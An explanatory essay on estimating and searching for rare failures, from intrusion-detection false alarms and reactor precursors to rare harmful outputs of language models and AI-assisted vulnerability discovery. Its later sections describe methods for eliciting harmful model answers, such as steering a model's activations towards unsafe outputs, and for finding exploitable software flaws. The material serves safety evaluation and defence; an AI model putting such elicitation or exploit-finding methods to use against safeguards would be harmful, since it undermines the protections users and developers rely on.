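Suppose a detector checks 10 million inputs, of which 10 are dangerous. It catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- Real alarms: 9
- False alarms: 0.01 × 9,999,990 ≈ 100,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 9 ÷ 100,009 ≈ 0.009%, or about one in 11,000

At one minute per alarm, an analyst would need about 1,700 hours to check them all. Catching the tenth dangerous input would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only 9 of the harmless inputs, fewer than one in a million. For this reason, Axelsson (1999) concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. In 2020, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* still listed neglect of the base rate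 among the field's common pitfalls.

The number of alarms also doesn't indicate whether a threat exists. If none of the inputs were dangerous, the detector would still raise about 100,000 alarms. That number would vary by a few hundred by chance, so a difference of nine would be impossible to notice.

### False alarms in network intrusion detection

These detectors suit computer networks because harmless traffic is plentiful and attackers keep inventing new methods. Traditional systems look for signs of known attacks, while anomaly-based systems learn what normal traffic looks like and flag everything else. A common design, described in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Network Intrusion Detection using Augmented Negative Pairs* (2025), uses an autoencoder trained to compress and rebuild records of harmless traffic, and flags any record that it rebuilds badly. The paper describes the false alarm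 rates of such detectors as too high for practical use. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) explains that these rates are high because a detector trained only on harmless traffic cannot distinguish a new kind of harmless traffic from an attack.

Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *IDSForge*, report much better results. Their detector also trains only on harmless traffic, but it produces readable rules for each server, such as an average packet length between 430 and 610 bytes together with 9 to 22 packets sent. It flags any connection that fits none of the rules. When analysts mark too many alarms as false, the system retrains on those cases and rewrites its rules. On six public datasets, its F1 score was at least 98.79%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are real (P) with the share of attacks caught (R):

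F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Because F1 depends on P, it also depends on how common attacks are. In the corrected version of a popular dataset that Zaro used, about one connection in six is an attack. Take an invented detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless connections:

| | One in six is an attack | 10 in 10 million are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that are real | 99% | 0.05% |
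| F1 | 0.99 | 0.001 |

So a detector can have an excellent F1 score on a public dataset and still raise a very large number of false alarms on a real network. Performance also varies between datasets. *Expectations Versus Reality* (2024) found that Kitsune, an earlier anomaly detector, was 99% accurate on two datasets focused on internet-connected devices, but only 55% accurate on the dataset that Zaro later used in corrected form.

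Zaro's main experiment is closer to a test of unprecedented attacks. He trained four classifiers on harmless traffic and several families of attack, leaving out one family at a time. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, the classifiers caught at least 99.9% of attacks from families they had trained on, but on average between 23% and 76% of attacks from the missing family. Two detectors trained only on harmless traffic did not close the gap. Zaro did not test *IDSForge*, which might have done better.

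Rule-based systems also miss attacks and raise false alarms. In a small test in *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026), the widely used program Suricata caught 61 of 105 attacks and raised 97 false alarms. A model trained on benchmark data raised one alarm, which was correct, and missed nearly all the other attacks. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) counted an average of about 46,000 alerts a day from such rules at a security operations centre. Analysts who already receive that many alerts have little time to check another 100,000 that are almost all false.

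### Choosing a response to an alarm

An alarm that is almost certainly false can still be worth acting on if the response takes little time or effort. A hospital's software could pass an unusual scan to a radiologist instead of labelling it, and a delivery robot could slow down in a street unlike any in its training data. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times instead.

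An organisation can also use a detector to select cases for closer inspection. If a second check dismissed 99.9% of the 100,000 false alarms and kept the 9 real ones, an analyst would have only about 109 cases to examine. The second check would have to use some information about what makes an input harmful, because repeating the test for unfamiliarity would mostly flag the same harmless inputs again. Musser and Garriott note that many organisations use anomaly detection only to complement systems that look for known attacks. This is sensible because they are no worse protected than before if the detector misses an attack, provided nobody treats the lack of an alarm as evidence of safety.

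## Estimating the chance of a failure never observed

A long run of tests without a failure is better evidence of safety than a detector that raises no alarm, and statisticians can calculate how strong that evidence is. It is often weaker than one would hope. For example, showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million tests without a failure. Engineers and researchers have found ways to estimate small probabilities with far fewer tests, but each method adds an assumption that the tests don't check.

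### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and n independent tests produce no failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If people then use the system 10 million times, up to 3,000 failures would still be consistent with the tests, though the true number may be zero. The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use, so 10,000 tests in dry weather give no bound on failures in rain.

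Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road accidents in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet without a single death would have to drive

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years to cover the required distance. One death along the way would raise that distance to about 435 million miles. If the developers changed the software halfway, the earlier miles would, strictly speaking, be evidence only about the old version. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) call reliance on road tests alone the "approval trap" in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes how BMW assessed a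 car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams.

### How a prior changes the estimate

A Bayesian estimate gives a single probability instead of a bound. It combines the test results with a prior, which states how plausible each value of p was before the tests. After a clean run, the estimate depends heavily on that prior. These are the results for 10,000 clean tests:

| Belief before the tests | Estimated chance that the next use fails | Expected failures in 10 million uses |
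|---|---|---|
| Every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| As above, but with confidence in the design worth a million clean tests | 1 in a million | 10 |
| A 50% chance that the system cannot fail, otherwise as in the first row | 1 in 100 million | 0.1 |

The first row comes from the formula 1/(n + 2), which Werling and colleagues also use for a sensor that has never failed. The three estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, even though they use the same tests. More clean tests would lower all three without showing which prior was right. A prior based on experience with similar systems can still be reasonable, but a developer who simply feels confident could choose one that gives almost any estimate.

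### Accidents that almost happened

Many dangerous systems have several barriers, all of which must fail before anyone gets hurt. An event tree is a diagram of the ways in which each barrier can hold or fail. For three barriers, the probability of an accident is

P(1 fails) · P(2 fails | 1 failed) · P(3 fails | 1 and 2 failed)

If each barrier fails once in 100 times and the failures are independent, the result is one in a million. If the second barrier fails half the time once the first has failed, the result is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01, or one in 20,000, which is 50 times higher. Here is what to expect on average from 10,000 uses:

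| | Independent barriers | Second barrier depends on the first |
|---|---|---|
| First barrier fails | 100 | 100 |
| First and second fail | 1 | 50 |
| All three fail | 0.01 | 0.5 |

Most likely neither case would produce an accident, so accident records would not distinguish them. An engineer could still distinguish them by counting partial failures, because 50 double failures are hard to mistake for one. Safety engineers call such partial failures precursors. The eroded seals on the space shuttle were an example.

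However, precursors alone do not get the estimate below the rule of three. In the right-hand column, only 50 uses depended on the third barrier, and suppose it held every time. Its failure rate could then still be as high as 3/50, which gives

0.01 × 0.5 × 3/50 = 3 in 10,000

This is the same bound as before. To tighten it, engineers need separate tests of the third barrier, and they must assume that the barrier works as well in a real emergency, after two other barriers have failed, as it did in those tests.

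Werling and colleagues give the illustrative example of a car that has a camera, a lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and a radar, and brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians, so their estimated failure rates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the failures are independent, at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters. Reaching that estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops, or 100 times as much data.

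They assume independence only for a first analysis, because the sensors work in different ways. But if heavy snow blinded the camera and the lidar together in one encounter out of 2,000, the car would fail to brake about 45 times as often as estimated, and the 1,000 test encounters would have a 60% chance of including no such case.

Nuclear engineers have the longest experience with precursors. For each reported fault at a reactor, analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its contractors enter the actual failures into an event tree and calculate the probability that the remaining barriers would also have failed, leading to serious core damage. Dividing the sum of these probabilities by the years of reactor operation gives an accident rate. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), by Minarick and Kukielka, identified 169 precursors in American records from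 1969 to 1979 and estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which relied mainly on calculated failure rates for components, had estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years.

One of those precursors shows how barriers can fail together. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire. It burned through cables that served several safety systems, and the operators had to improvise to keep the core covered with water.

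American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core-damage accident like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. The rates estimated in 1982 imply about 7 to 18 such accidents over that time. The reforms after Three Mile Island may have made reactors much safer, or the estimate may have been too high from the start. The lack of accidents cannot show which, and by the rule of three it is still consistent with a rate as high as about 0.75 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years.

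### Extrapolating from milder events

Some dangers are larger versions of ordinary events. Suppose that in 100 years a river has risen more than 1 metre above normal 100 times, more than 2 metres 10 times and more than 3 metres once. Each extra metre makes a flood ten times rarer, so a flood above 5 metres should happen about once in 10,000 years.

Extreme-value theory gives this kind of extrapolation a mathematical basis. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of curve. In the first, extreme values become rarer by a roughly constant factor with each step up, as with the river. The second has a fixed upper limit, and in the third, very large values are much more common. An analyst fits a curve to the highest observations and uses it to estimate how often higher ones will occur.

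As with untested drug doses, the analyst has to assume that the same mechanism produces both the mild and the severe events. If a dam upstream fails when the river passes 4 metres, floods above 5 metres will be far more common than the curve implies.

Even if the mechanism stays the same, a few hundred observations leave much room for error. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, fitted extreme-value curves to sets of 400 simulated summers. The range of results included the correct frequencies of very rare heat waves, but the results varied so much with the summers used that the team considered them too unreliable to use.

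### Splitting a rare event into stages

If engineers have a simulator, they can create their own precursors. They choose a series of thresholds F₁, F₂ and so on, each closer to failure than the last, and use the same product as for an event tree:

P(failure) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(failure | last threshold)

A one-in-a-million failure becomes six stages that each happen one time in ten. This method is called splitting, or subset simulation in one common form, which works as follows:

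1. Run the simulator many times from random starting points, and score each run by how close it came to failure.
2. Keep the top tenth. The lowest score among them becomes the first threshold.
3. Copy these runs and vary the copies at random until there are as many runs as before, rejecting any variation that falls below the threshold.
4. Score the new runs, raise the threshold, and repeat until a sizeable share of them fail.
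5. Multiply the fractions from all the stages.

With real barriers, engineers ran out of cases for the last stage because only 50 uses had reached it. In a simulator, they can start runs from near-failures as often as they like. According to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), estimating a failure probability of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes around 10 million ordinary runs, but only about 100,000 with subset simulation.

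The method works only if the score is a good guide to which runs are heading for failure. Lancelin and colleagues tested this with week-long heat waves over France and the American Midwest in PlaSim, a fairly simple physics-based climate model. Every simulated summer began on 2 July, and the heat wave had to begin on 1 August. At set times, the algorithm duplicated promising simulations and stopped others, then corrected the final probabilities for this selection. The usual score is the current temperature, but the temperature in mid-July is a poor guide to a heat wave in August. The team therefore trained a neural network on 100 years of PlaSim weather and used its forecasts as the score. They checked the results against 50,000 ordinary simulations:

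| Method | Simulated summers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 400 | Accurate up to heat waves that occur about once in 50 years |
| Splitting, scored by current temperature | 400 | Stopped finding hotter heat waves beyond about once in 100 years |
| Splitting, scored by the network's forecasts | 400 | Accurate up to once in 50,000 years |
| The network alone, without PlaSim | 50,000 | Wrong even for heat waves that occur about once a decade |

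For heat waves that occur once in 10,000 years, the new method needed up to 100 times less computation than ordinary simulation, although the gain in precision for France was much smaller. The network could identify which of PlaSim's summers were likely to turn extreme, but it could not simulate extreme summers correctly by itself.

The poor score wasted computing time and made heat waves appear to have an upper limit that they do not have in PlaSim. That false limit could reassure planners who had no reference to check it against. The good score gives accurate frequencies only for PlaSim's climate, and Lancelin and colleagues did not examine how closely PlaSim's rare heat waves match real ones.

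### Rare outputs of language models

A language model responds to a prompt with a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Users send these models billions of prompts a day, and a failure that happens once in a million prompts would happen about 1,000 times in every billion. Developers can rerun a model as often as they can afford, so they can use all these methods without a separate simulator.

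Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the problem using a distribution of inputs x, a model M, and a yes-or-no property C of the model's output. The task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) is "yes" when that probability is too small to measure by sampling. They tested methods on three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as English words in random order. The rare event was the model producing one particular token next. They picked tokens whose probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion random inputs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

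Two of the methods used importance sampling, which oversamples inputs that are more likely to cause the event and then corrects for the oversampling. If p(x) is the original probability of an input and q(x) is its probability under the new distribution, each occurrence of the event counts as p(x)/q(x). For example, if the new distribution makes an input 1,000 times as likely, each event that input causes counts as a thousandth of an occurrence.

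Another method can estimate the event's probability without finding an input that causes it. It records the model's internal numbers just before the output and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. This assumes the two parts are independent, the same kind of assumption as for the three barriers.

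Importance sampling gave the best estimates, and the recombination method also did better than ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that causes the event. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that it is hopeless to search for an input that gives a chosen output. Yet we can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the function as random.

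Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found weaknesses in both approaches on the same benchmark. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no occurrences, so its estimate was exactly zero. The recombination method overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu introduced a form of splitting that works on the model's internal numbers and raises the threshold as the target token gets closer to being the model's first choice.

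Which method came out best depended on how they scored errors. Wu and Hilton had used a rule in which p is the true probability and e is the estimate:

loss = p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu's rule stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. When it penalized both about equally, splitting did best on two of the models and tied with recombination on the third. When it penalized underestimates much more, recombination did best because its estimates were usually too high. Overestimates may suit someone worried about a catastrophe, but they would waste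 the time of someone who has to investigate every warning.

These results come from models far smaller than any in commercial use, and producing a single token is a much simpler event than giving a harmful answer. Some of the internal states that splitting explores may not correspond to any real text. The true probabilities are also uncertain, because a one-in-a-billion token appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference runs.

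### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, applied extreme-value methods to full-sized models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that has produced only safe answers may still have a small probability of producing a harmful one. The researchers measure that probability for each prompt, then study how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases.

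In their method, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two:

| Number of prompts | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see no harmful answer, but could forecast that at least one of 100,000 prompts would produce one fairly often. To do this, the developer takes the ten prompts most likely to produce a harmful answer, transforms their probabilities of doing so, and fits a straight line to the results.

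The researchers tested this method on prompts that asked Claude models for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than generating and judging many answers. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. About 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but some missed by far more, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities.

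A factor of 50 is a large error, but a developer can still use such a forecast to judge whether to expect trouble at ten thousand prompts or not for a very long time. The forecasts assume that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. Attackers who invent a new kind of prompt would break that assumption, much as the failing dam breaks the pattern of the river's floods. The study's largest deployments were also only about 1,000 times the size of the test set, whereas a popular model may receive a million times as many prompts as its developers tested.

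### Harmful answers after thousands of tries

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how misleading a single answer can be. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. They first took the answer each model produces when it always picks the most likely token, then sampled 10,000 answers to each request:

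| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on the answers instead of the prompts. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity to push it towards harmful answers. They then sampled from this version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

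The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 samples, the team could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time at that rate. The method works only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. If it rarely gives some type of harmful answer that the original can give, a small sample will probably miss that type and the estimate will be too low. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others.

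*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of extreme behaviour using only a model's answers. A program turns random numbers into prompts, and splitting steers those numbers towards prompts that cause worse behaviour. The researchers tested ten open models and two leading commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for extremely long answers, which waste computing power. They also tested the open models for endless repetition. The method found severe cases in every model and could estimate their probability with as few as 200 prompts.

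Splitting works well for length because length is a matter of degree, so an answer of 5,000 tokens is a natural step towards one of 10,000. The probabilities varied substantially with how the program generated prompts. Eshra and colleagues present them as a way to compare models under the same conditions, and warn against reading them as failure rates in real use.

Many harms have no such natural scale. Wang and colleagues therefore build the score from examples, by measuring how close a case is, in a neural network's internal representation, to known failures. They estimated how often people would get a model to break its safety rules if at least one user in 1,000 was trying to. Their estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the test cannot confirm that the estimates are that accurate. The method needs labelled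 failures to build the score and, for language models, to correct the final estimate. It can therefore measure how rare a known failure is, but it can't be used for a failure that nobody has ever seen.

### Defining the failure first

All these methods need a definition of failure before they can produce a probability. Wu and Hilton's method needs a yes-or-no property, Eshra and colleagues' method needs a measure of severity, and an event tree contains only the barriers and accidents that its designers thought of. Even the rule of three depends on what the testers looked for. If researchers in a drug trial check 10,000 patients only for heart attacks and find none, the result gives no bound on the rate of liver damage.

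*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Safety engineers first list what could go wrong, such as a missing warning, and rate how serious it would be. They consider a missing warning minor because the pilots should see the sign anyway, so they allow it to happen up to once in 1,000 flight hours. They then divide this allowance among the possible causes. Because missed signs are on the list, the neural network that detects the signs is given a limit of 2 such failures in 10,000 flights.

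A hazard that is not on the list gets no limit and no estimate. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes under ISO 26262, an international safety standard for cars. The standard covers potholes only if someone has written a requirement about them, such as having the car slow down on a bad road. Without that requirement, a car that drives into a pothole at full speed has not malfunctioned under the standard, and nobody has to work out how often it will happen.

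## Searching code and simulators for failures that have not happened

One reproducible example of a failure is enough for engineers to fix it, even if they don't know how often it will happen. They can often produce such an example by studying the system itself or running it under conditions that have never arisen. This search doesn't rely on past outcomes, so engineers can use it on a system that has never failed.

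Take an invented hospital pump that delivers a drug over several hours. Its software contains the line

rate = dose / hours

The pump has treated 10,000 patients without trouble because every nurse so far has entered at least one hour. But a tester who reads the line of code can suspect that zero hours would cause a problem, enter zero on a pump with no patient attached, and watch the software crash.

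The tester has access to the mechanism because the code is in effect a structural causal model of the pump's calculations. Entering a zero is the intervention do(hours = 0). The tester can also try any other value, so positivity is not a problem.

Most searches repeat four steps:

1. Propose a condition under which the system might fail, either at random or by reasoning about how it works.
2. Run the system under that condition, or trace through the code what it would do.
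3. Test whether the result counts as a failure.
4. Use the result to choose the next condition, for example one close to a near-failure.

The third step can be harder than it looks. A crash is easy to recognise, but if the pump delivered the drug ten times too fast, the software would keep running, and only someone who knew the intended rate would notice the error.

A confirmed failure is strong evidence because other people can repeat it, while a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence because the failure may be somewhere nobody looked. Engineers can sometimes prove that a system never fails, but *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that such proofs become difficult for large systems, so people often apply them to simplified models or to parts of the system.

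### Steering simulated aircraft towards each other

Adaptive stress testing is a way to search a simulator for likely accidents. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They had the prototypes only as finished software, so they could run them but not see how they worked. In the simulator, a learning algorithm chose how the pilots flew whenever they had no instruction to follow, and it earned rewards as follows:

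- At each step, it received log p(x), where p(x) is how likely pilots are to fly in the chosen way x.
- If the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, it received a large bonus.
- If the run ended without such a near collision, it lost d points, where d was the closest distance between the aircraft.

The distance penalty shows which unsuccessful attempts came close. The first reward steers the algorithm toward likely accidents, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. For example, suppose one near collision requires three independent pilot manoeuvres, each with a probability of one in ten, and another requires a single manoeuvre with a probability of one in a million. The first near collision has a probability of one in 1,000, so it receives a higher reward. Without this reward, a search might keep returning accidents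 that no system could prevent, such as an oncoming car swerving across the road at the last moment.

The team searched 100 starting situations with two aircraft and found near collisions in 18 of them. With three aircraft, they found near collisions in 25 of 100. These figures are not accident rates, because the team picked starting situations that were likely to lead to near collisions and the algorithm then searched for ways to cause them. When the team ran ordinary random simulations of two-aircraft situations for the same computing time, they found no near collisions.

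In some of the three-aircraft cases, all three pilots were told to climb at the same rate, so the aircraft kept converging without gaining any vertical separation. The prototypes coordinated their instructions in pairs, and each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew about this problem, so the finding was not new, but it is good evidence that the method finds real faults.

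Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace. In other simulations, near collisions were 17% to 54% less likely overall with ACAS X. The team searched 2,700 starting situations for cases in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, and found 28 near collisions, from 10 of the situations. The opposite search found 39, from 22 situations. Someone who looked only at the averages would have missed the rare situations in which ACAS X did worse.

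*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The algorithm controlled both the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. It found collisions by exploiting a weakness in the driving program, which ignored anyone who was not yet in the road. The researchers already knew about this weakness and used it to show that the search could find failures.

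A simulator can reveal only failures that its rules can produce. In the aircraft simulator, the radar readings contained no errors and every pilot obeyed the first instruction after five seconds, so the search could never find an accident caused by a faulty reading or a disobedient pilot. The rules can also make some accidents too likely. In several near collisions, one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another. Real pilots would do this less often, because ACAS X alerts them to nearby traffic well before it gives an instruction. The simulator did not include those alerts.

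### Turning past hurricanes into worse ones

Some newer weather models let researchers search more directly, because software can calculate how a small change to any starting value would alter the forecast. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used such a model to look for storms like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west in 2012 and devastated the East Coast of the United States. No other hurricane on record had taken such a turn. They started from Hurricane Fiona, which in 2022 had followed a much more common path north to Canada, and minimised a loss with three parts:

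loss = (forecast − target)² + a · (change to the starting weather)² + b · (change in the first hour)²

The forecast is a measure of air pressure near where Sandy came ashore, and the target is an extremely low value. The second part of the loss keeps the starting weather close to what really happened, and the third keeps out noise that would vanish within hours. Using a method called gradient descent, a computer ran the forecast, calculated which small changes to the starting weather would reduce the loss, made those changes and repeated the process 1,000 times.

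In the unaltered forecast, the storm ended up near Nova Scotia with a pressure of 976 hPa. In the altered one, it turned west and reached the target area at 919 hPa, which would make it stronger than Sandy (940 hPa). The same method turned four other hurricanes into storms of 922 to 936 hPa in the same area. Hakim and Agrawal also ran 1,000 forecasts of Fiona with random changes of similar size, and none came close to the altered storm.

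These storms are plausible, but their probabilities are unknown. The altered Fiona depended on a mass of cold air near the limit of local records for the time of year. The model's grid points were also about 300 km apart, too far to represent the core of a hurricane. Its unaltered forecast put Fiona's pressure at 985–990 hPa for most of the period, while the real storm's pressure was 930–935 hPa. Versions with finer grids produced a similar storm in nearly the same place, with pressures of 927 and 929 hPa. But all the versions combine physical equations with corrections learned from past weather, and the cyclone experiment showed how badly learned rules can fail for unfamiliar storms. Hakim and Agrawal recommend repeating the forecasts in a detailed physics-based model.

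The search used Hurricane Sandy as its target, so it found new ways for a known type of disaster to happen. Emergency planners could still use the results to check whether their defences would withstand a storm stronger than Sandy.

### Reading a program for flaws

Software testers can look for failures by running the actual program on a spare computer. This avoids the main doubt about simulated failures, which is whether they would happen in the real system. Software testing has also produced the strongest evidence so far that a learned system can find dangers that have never caused harm.

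In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they used it in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. They then assigned separate copies of the model to different files, starting with the highest-rated ones. Each copy read the code, identified a possible flaw, ran the program to test for it, and repeated these steps until it either gave up or wrote a report with steps for reproducing the flaw. Finally, another copy judged whether the flaw was real and important.

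The team concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using, partly because these errors are easy to verify. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects them as the program runs, so nobody has to rely on the model's judgment. In earlier work with another Claude model, Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files of the web browser Firefox and sent 112 reports to its developer, Mozilla. According to Carlini and colleagues, every report described a real bug.

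The oldest flaw found with Mythos Preview was 27 years old. It was in the code that OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, uses to track which data has arrived over a network. The code contained two mistakes that seemed harmless. One was a missing check, and the other could cause a crash only if a number met two conditions that appeared to contradict each other. The missing check let through numbers so extreme that the computer's arithmetic wrapped around, and then both conditions held. Ordinary network traffic never contains such numbers, so records of normal use would not have revealed the flaw. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it.

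ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek newspaper article, reports objections from Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who helped stop the 2017 WannaCry attack. He argued that Anthropic had spent nearly $20,000 on a flaw in OpenBSD that attackers could not exploit. But that sum paid for about 1,000 runs, which also produced several dozen other findings, and Carlini and colleagues say that an attacker could have used the flaw to crash machines remotely. His stronger objection is that few researchers had a reason to examine OpenBSD's code, because it has about 0.1% of the market and pays no rewards for finding bugs, which may partly explain why the flaw lasted 27 years.

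### Crashes and broken permissions

Fuzzing, the standard automatic method, feeds a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and watches for crashes. By August 2023, Google's OSS-Fuzz project had helped fix more than 10,000 flaws this way. But fuzzing can easily miss a failure that requires an unusual condition. If a program fails for only one value of a 32-bit number, each random guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of hitting it. Someone reading the code might notice the problem on the line that uses the number.

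FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, is among the most heavily fuzzed software in the world. Mythos Preview still found a 16-year-old flaw in it that appears only when a single video frame is divided into far more pieces than in any normal video. Carlini and colleagues also ran several models on about 7,000 parts of projects that OSS-Fuzz covers. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest types, while two earlier models caused roughly 250 to 275 each.

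Fuzzing also misses failures that cause no crash. For example, a clinic's website might check whether a visitor has logged in, but not whether the medical record on the screen belongs to that visitor. It would show people each other's records without producing an error. To recognise this as a failure, a tester has to know what the website is supposed to do.

The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that NOVA, an automated system built by its research group, Unit 42, had found thousands of flaws like this. According to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs*, NOVA read the code of 3,915 open-source projects in two months and found 14,090 vulnerabilities. Only 8% were in the categories that fuzzers handle well. The mix depended on the programming language, with memory errors common in C and C++ projects and broken permissions common in PHP, Java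 and Python projects, so the 8% figure doesn't show what share of the flaws in any given program fuzzers would miss.

Outsiders also cannot check the results. NOVA's own validation process confirmed the flaws, and Unit 42 has not named the affected projects or published catalogue numbers for the flaws. The best sign that the flaws are real is Unit 42's own comparison with public records, which found matches for 85 of them. Most of the matching records appeared two to eight weeks after NOVA had found the flaws. The total is also a poor guide to open-source software in general, since fewer than 100 projects accounted for over half the findings.

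### 37,966 candidates and 217 fixes

Anthropic (2026) publishes counts of the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software. These are the figures for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 629 |

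A week later, the security vendor VulnCheck published a harsh assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, Anthropic's public list of individual findings. The reason for the gap between 217 and 629 is unclear. VulnCheck also searched other public records and attributed to Anthropic 442 entries in the CVE catalogue of known software flaws, about 0.5% of all entries published in 2026.

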